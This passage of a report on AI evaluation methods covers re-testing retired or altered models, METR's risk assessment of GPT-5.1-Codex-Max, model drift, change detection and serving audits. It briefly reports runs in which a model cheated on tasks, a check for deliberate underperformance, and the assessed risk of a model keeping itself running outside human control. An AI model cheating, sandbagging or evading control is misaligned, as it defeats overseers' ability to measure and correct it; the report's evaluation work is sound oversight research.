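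Closed models are also harder to judge because their developers usually hide the reasoning. For coding, hiding it raised the judge's error from 0.18 to 0.62. The judge still beat the simple assumption for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.

### METR's risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Errors in old scores matter most when safety decisions rely on those scores. In November 2025, METR assessed the risk that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain resources and keep itself running outside human control. The assessment also covered models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. It concluded that the risk was low, based partly on a comparison with an older model.

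METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the new model had one of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 75 to 350 minutes), which fitted the existing trend. Extending that trend to April 2026 gave an upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger.

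Errors that both models share cancel out in the comparison, as in METR's long-run trend, so the comparison is more reliable than the wide confidence interval suggests. For example, when METR checked for broken tasks, reviewers who read failed runs found seven that were ambiguous or required something the model didn't have. Removing them raised both models' horizons by about 28%, so the older result had been too low, but the ratio between the two models stayed about the same.

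The forecast is more vulnerable to such corrections. The last column below shows the result if the upper estimate grows by the same factor as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon.

| Treatment of the results | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Upper estimate for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without the seven tasks | about 2 h 55 min | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
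| Also counting cheating as success | not reported | 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

The last row is an extreme case, because METR had good reason to reject runs in which the model clearly cheated. Removing only tasks that models failed also biases the result upwards. But the table shows that a shared error of about 50% would be enough to raise the forecast above 20 hours without changing the comparison with GPT-5.

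Re-testing even older models could also change the forecast, because their results determine the growth rate. When METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, the trend changed by about 20%. If re-testing made the trend steeper by that much, a forecast seven months ahead would rise by roughly a quarter, assuming horizons double every four months. Together with the correction for broken tasks, that increase would put the upper estimate at about 22 hours. Because this exceeds 20 hours, METR's argument would no longer cover the models, though it wouldn't show that they were dangerous.

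The upper estimate was plausible. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, although it came from another company and was tested on the expanded set of tasks.

Revising only GPT-5's figure would have a different effect. A higher figure would make the step to the new model look smaller and strengthen the claim that it was a modest improvement, while a lower figure would make the step look larger. The two models came out about three and a half months apart, so GPT-5's horizon would have to fall to about 90 minutes before the step was faster than one doubling every four months. An error that large in only one model is possible but less likely, because METR tested both on largely the same tasks.

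Other premises don't depend on GPT-5's score. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two software projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. Agents had done much worse in ordinary work than on benchmarks, sometimes making serious mistakes when running a vending machine or organising a party. METR checked only 81 transcripts, but found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was deliberately underperforming.

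OpenAI's assurances to METR, which METR did not verify, would mostly stand as well. OpenAI said that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and did not rely on it for critical safety work. It also said that METR's measurements matched what the company expected from the increase in training computation. METR would need to ask about this again if the measurements changed.

One could reply that a higher score for an old model need not mean a higher risk. Correcting GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 2 hours 55 minutes would not change the model or anything people had done with it. METR relies partly on experience with earlier models to judge what a given horizon means. If GPT-5 had turned out to be harmless at a longer horizon than METR first measured, serious harm might also require a longer horizon than METR had thought.

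This reply works well when the correction comes from broken tasks or a statistical mistake, but less well when the model scores higher because of better elicitation. People may have used the older model for months without drawing on the ability that the new method reveals, so their experience is little evidence of how dangerous that ability is. They can start using that ability once the method is public. The reply is also weaker when applied to the 20-hour limit, because METR partly explained that limit with specific projects, such as rebuilding a video game by playing it. If a re-test showed that an older model could already complete such projects, METR would have to reconsider its argument, even if the model had seemed harmless.

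## When older models are withdrawn or altered

Evaluators can re-test a reference panel only while its models are available and unchanged. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the subject of METR's November 2025 risk assessment, for shutdown on 23 July 2026. Evaluators who developed a better method after that date could no longer try it on the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside software use its models.

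A model can also change while it stays available. The developer may point its name to a newer version, or change the software and hardware that run it. Even an unchanged older model may not work with a new scaffold.

### Retirement schedules

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. For most current models, the earliest planned retirement date is a year after release. The forum thread *Deprecation notice* contains a list of 2026 shutdowns that OpenAI emailed to developers. A forum user later added a fuller table, which is the source of the GPT-5 date below.

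| Model | Earlier use | End of access through the developer's API |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One of two models that set the scale of Epoch AI's index | 28 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | AISI's comparison of token budgets | 15 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR's risk assessment | 23 July 2026 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 release) | One of three judges in HELM's 2025 benchmark | 23 October 2026 |
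| GPT-5 | The other model that sets the scale of Epoch AI's index | 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's scaffold test | 22 January 2027 |

Epoch AI can keep calculating its index from stored scores. But it can't use Anthropic's API to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a new benchmark, and it will soon have the same problem with GPT-5. HELM's guide *Reproducing Leaderboards* uses a version of GPT-3.5 as its example. According to the forum table, OpenAI shut that version down in September 2024.

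METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation, so 60 days is long enough to run existing tests on a retiring model. It doesn't help with tests that evaluators develop later. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so some may stay available there longer, but evaluators would have to check that those versions behave the same way.

In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the newest version of its API, which now returns an error if a request includes them. Earlier versions still accept these settings for older models. Evaluators who want to repeat an old protocol exactly may therefore need an earlier version of the API as well as the old model.

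### METR's substitutes for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

METR had already met this problem when it extended its trend back to 2019, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested davinci-002 in place of GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of GPT-3.5 for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's time horizon paper. They plotted both under the original models' release dates because OpenAI advertised the substitutes as performing equally well.

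OpenAI released both substitutes in 2023, so the point for GPT-3 combines a date in 2020 with the results of a model three years newer. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and the trend is too flat. A rough calculation from the release dates suggests that if davinci-002's horizon were twice the original GPT-3's, METR's doubling time of 212 days would be about 9 days too long. The same error for GPT-3.5 would add only about 4 days, because GPT-3.5 is closer to the middle of the series. Both effects are small next to the trend's margin of error, but a doubled horizon would badly distort a direct comparison between GPT-3 and a neighbouring model.

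HELM had published results for text-davinci-002, one of the GPT-3.5 models that METR couldn't access. Someone could have tested OpenAI's claim by running gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the same questions with the same prompts and comparing the scores. The forum table gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both substitutes, so it is now too late to do this through OpenAI.

Anyone can still run GPT-2 because its weights are public, but it can process only about a thousand tokens at a time, too few for METR's scaffold. METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks, on the grounds that davinci-002, a far more capable model, had also scored zero on them.

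Davinci-002 also struggled with the scaffold, which weakens that argument. In one run it left out the required brackets around commands, even after a reminder, so the scaffold didn't recognise the commands. Some of its zeros may therefore reflect formatting errors rather than a lack of ability. This probably has little effect on METR's results, since removing GPT-2's assumed zeros barely changed them.

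### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to changes in hosted models. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. When the models were asked to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

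People have disputed whether GPT-4 became less able or only answered in a different form. On the prime numbers, the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called about 99% of the numbers composite. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so always answering "composite" would have scored 50%. The June result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could have identified primes by reasoning. Without the instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so the loss of step-by-step reasoning accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

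In programming, the direction of the change depended on the scoring rule.

| GPT-4 on 50 programming problems | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Correct after removing text that isn't code | 52% | 70% |

The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version scored 18 points higher than the March version, although chance could explain part of that gain because the test had only 50 problems.

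A change in a model's output format can harm a reference panel as much as a loss of ability. Evaluators who re-tested "GPT-4" on a new programming test in June without noting the version would have blamed the test for a drop in scores caused by formatting marks in the model's output.

A scaffold can also turn a difference in format into a large difference in score. With one widely used scaffold for answering questions from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer, but the scaffold couldn't parse it because it wasn't in the expected format.

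OpenAI offered the two versions as dated snapshots, so users could keep using one for a while by specifying its date. The March version ended on 26 March 2026, according to the forum table. OpenAI scheduled the June version for shutdown on 23 October. Outsiders can no longer use OpenAI's API to try other prompts on the June version, which would have been the simplest way to find out whether it could still reason about primes.

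### Detecting later changes

Hosted models keep changing. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models' predictions about materials for 18 months. After OpenAI changed an endpoint (the address at which a company serves a model) on 20 November 2024, the predictions' root-mean-square error, a measure of their typical error, shifted by nearly half a unit in a day. The paper advises researchers to report the exact model version and the date of each test.

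Running a benchmark often enough to catch such changes is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper check. They send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

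$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens. To test whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the requests between the periods many times, recalculating $S$ each time.

In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 algebra questions from MMLU each time.

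Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. This shows that a hosted model can change even when its weights are public. The change may be in the provider's software or hardware, and the method can't identify which or determine whether benchmark scores would change. The results don't show that open models change more often than closed ones, because most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open models.

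*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Its method for detecting changes needs only the model's ordinary output. The method finds prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between possible next tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can then greatly alter how often it chooses each one. It costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

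To recognise a real change, evaluators also need to know how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June 2023. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed by 2.8% for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive releases of open-weight chat models on a fixed set of questions. To estimate chance variation, it simulates 5,000 sets of scores without any change. It warns that its results don't apply to closed models without new measurements.

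### Keeping a panel usable

Each remedy preserves only some of what evaluators need.

| Remedy | Later tests it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots | Any, until shutdown | May last little more than a year |
| Stored transcripts | New scoring of old answers | No new tasks or prompts |
| Access to retired closed models | Any | Depends on the developer |
| Open-weight models | Any | Need correct serving and may not represent closed models |

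Providers don't reassign a dated snapshot's name to a newer model. Users still have to trust the provider not to change how it runs the snapshot, so it makes sense to monitor dated snapshots as well.

Stored transcripts are the easiest fallback. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' answers, so anyone can still apply a new scoring rule to GPT-4's answers from March 2023. METR's March 2026 correction also used only stored results. But transcripts can't show how a model would have done on a new task or with a larger token budget. For agents, evaluators should also store the files each run produces, because a new scoring script may need to open or execute them.

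Access to retired models would solve most of these problems. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models in significant internal use from then on. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

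Anthropic gave several reasons for its commitment to preserve model weights, including the value of research on past models. But outside evaluators can't use preserved weights unless the company runs the model for them, and Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

Claude Opus 3 is the only exception so far. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, by request, on its API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant requests liberally, but it makes no such promise for other models. METR measured Opus 3 in its 2025 study, so evaluators could use it as an anchor. However, Anthropic kept it available mainly because of its character and popularity, and linking evaluations requires more than one model.

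For its other retired models, Anthropic says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI's email recommended newer models and didn't mention access for researchers. Developers could support a reference panel by running each old model for a few weeks whenever evaluators change their method, which would cost much less than serving it all year.

Open-weight models are the only anchors that evaluators can keep without the developer's help. But a change of method can affect open and closed models differently, as in HELM's re-test of MMLU, so a panel of only open models could give the wrong correction for closed ones. Evaluators therefore also need closed models, and have to replace them as developers withdraw them.

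The best time to replace a closed model is during the notice period, when evaluators can still run it and its successor on the same tests. Because the original models were already gone, METR had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the substitutes were equivalent. Even a well-measured replacement adds some error. If each one adds an independent error of 10%, four in a row add about 20%.

### CAISI's check of its own serving

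An open-weight anchor model can give different results depending on the system that runs it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that hosting companies can save money by secretly serving a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights less precisely. Evaluators who run the model themselves avoid this risk but can still make setup mistakes.

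CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of how to handle this. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware and copied the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt, the length limits and how the model keeps its earlier reasoning. To rule out errors in this setup, it then reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

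GPQA-Diamond suits this check because it needs no tools or scaffold, so a mismatch in scores would probably mean a fault in how the model was served. A mismatch on an agent benchmark would be harder to interpret. For example, CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. Any of these could have caused a mismatch if CAISI had used that benchmark for the check.

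The system can still have faults even if a single score matches. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. Short questions also don't test whether the system handles long agent runs correctly.

Evaluators with a reference panel could repeat the check before every re-test and compare the result with their own earlier score. They could also record log-probabilities when they first run a model and compare them later, as Chauvin and colleagues do with hosted models. That comparison is more sensitive, but new hardware alone could change the log-probabilities, so a difference would be a reason to investigate before trusting the re-test.

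### Sending private tasks to outside companies

Re-testing a panel also risks exposing private tasks. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR keeps the others private so that AI developers don't train on them, accidentally or deliberately. But evaluators can test a closed model only by sending the tasks to the company that runs it, so if a panel includes closed models from several developers, they have to send the tasks to several companies.

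For open models, METR looks for a hosting company that runs the model correctly and reliably and promises not to store what customers send (zero data retention). Evaluators can't easily verify that promise, but they can keep their tasks away from hosting companies by running open models on servers they control. CAISI did this for its evaluation of V4 Pro, which included the private test PortBench.

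A leak of private test tasks wouldn't affect the scores of older models whose weights stay the same. It could raise the scores of later models that trained on those tasks, which would lead evaluators to overestimate progress. To limit this risk, evaluators could use public tasks for routine checks of older models and save the private tasks for full re-tests.

### Tasks newer than the models

Frozen models can't have trained on tasks written after their training ended, which gives them a clear advantage over current models. Their scores on a new public test are therefore free from contamination, even if later models eventually train on it.

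This works only if the tasks' content is also new. CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond, for example, consists of challenges from an existing cybersecurity platform, so a model could have seen some of them before CAISI assembled the benchmark. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing 50 recent programming problems and checking when public solutions first appeared.

Evaluators also have to control the model's tools, because a frozen model with web access can look up a solution published after its training. If they use a hosted model, they need to know that its developer hasn't trained it further under the same name.
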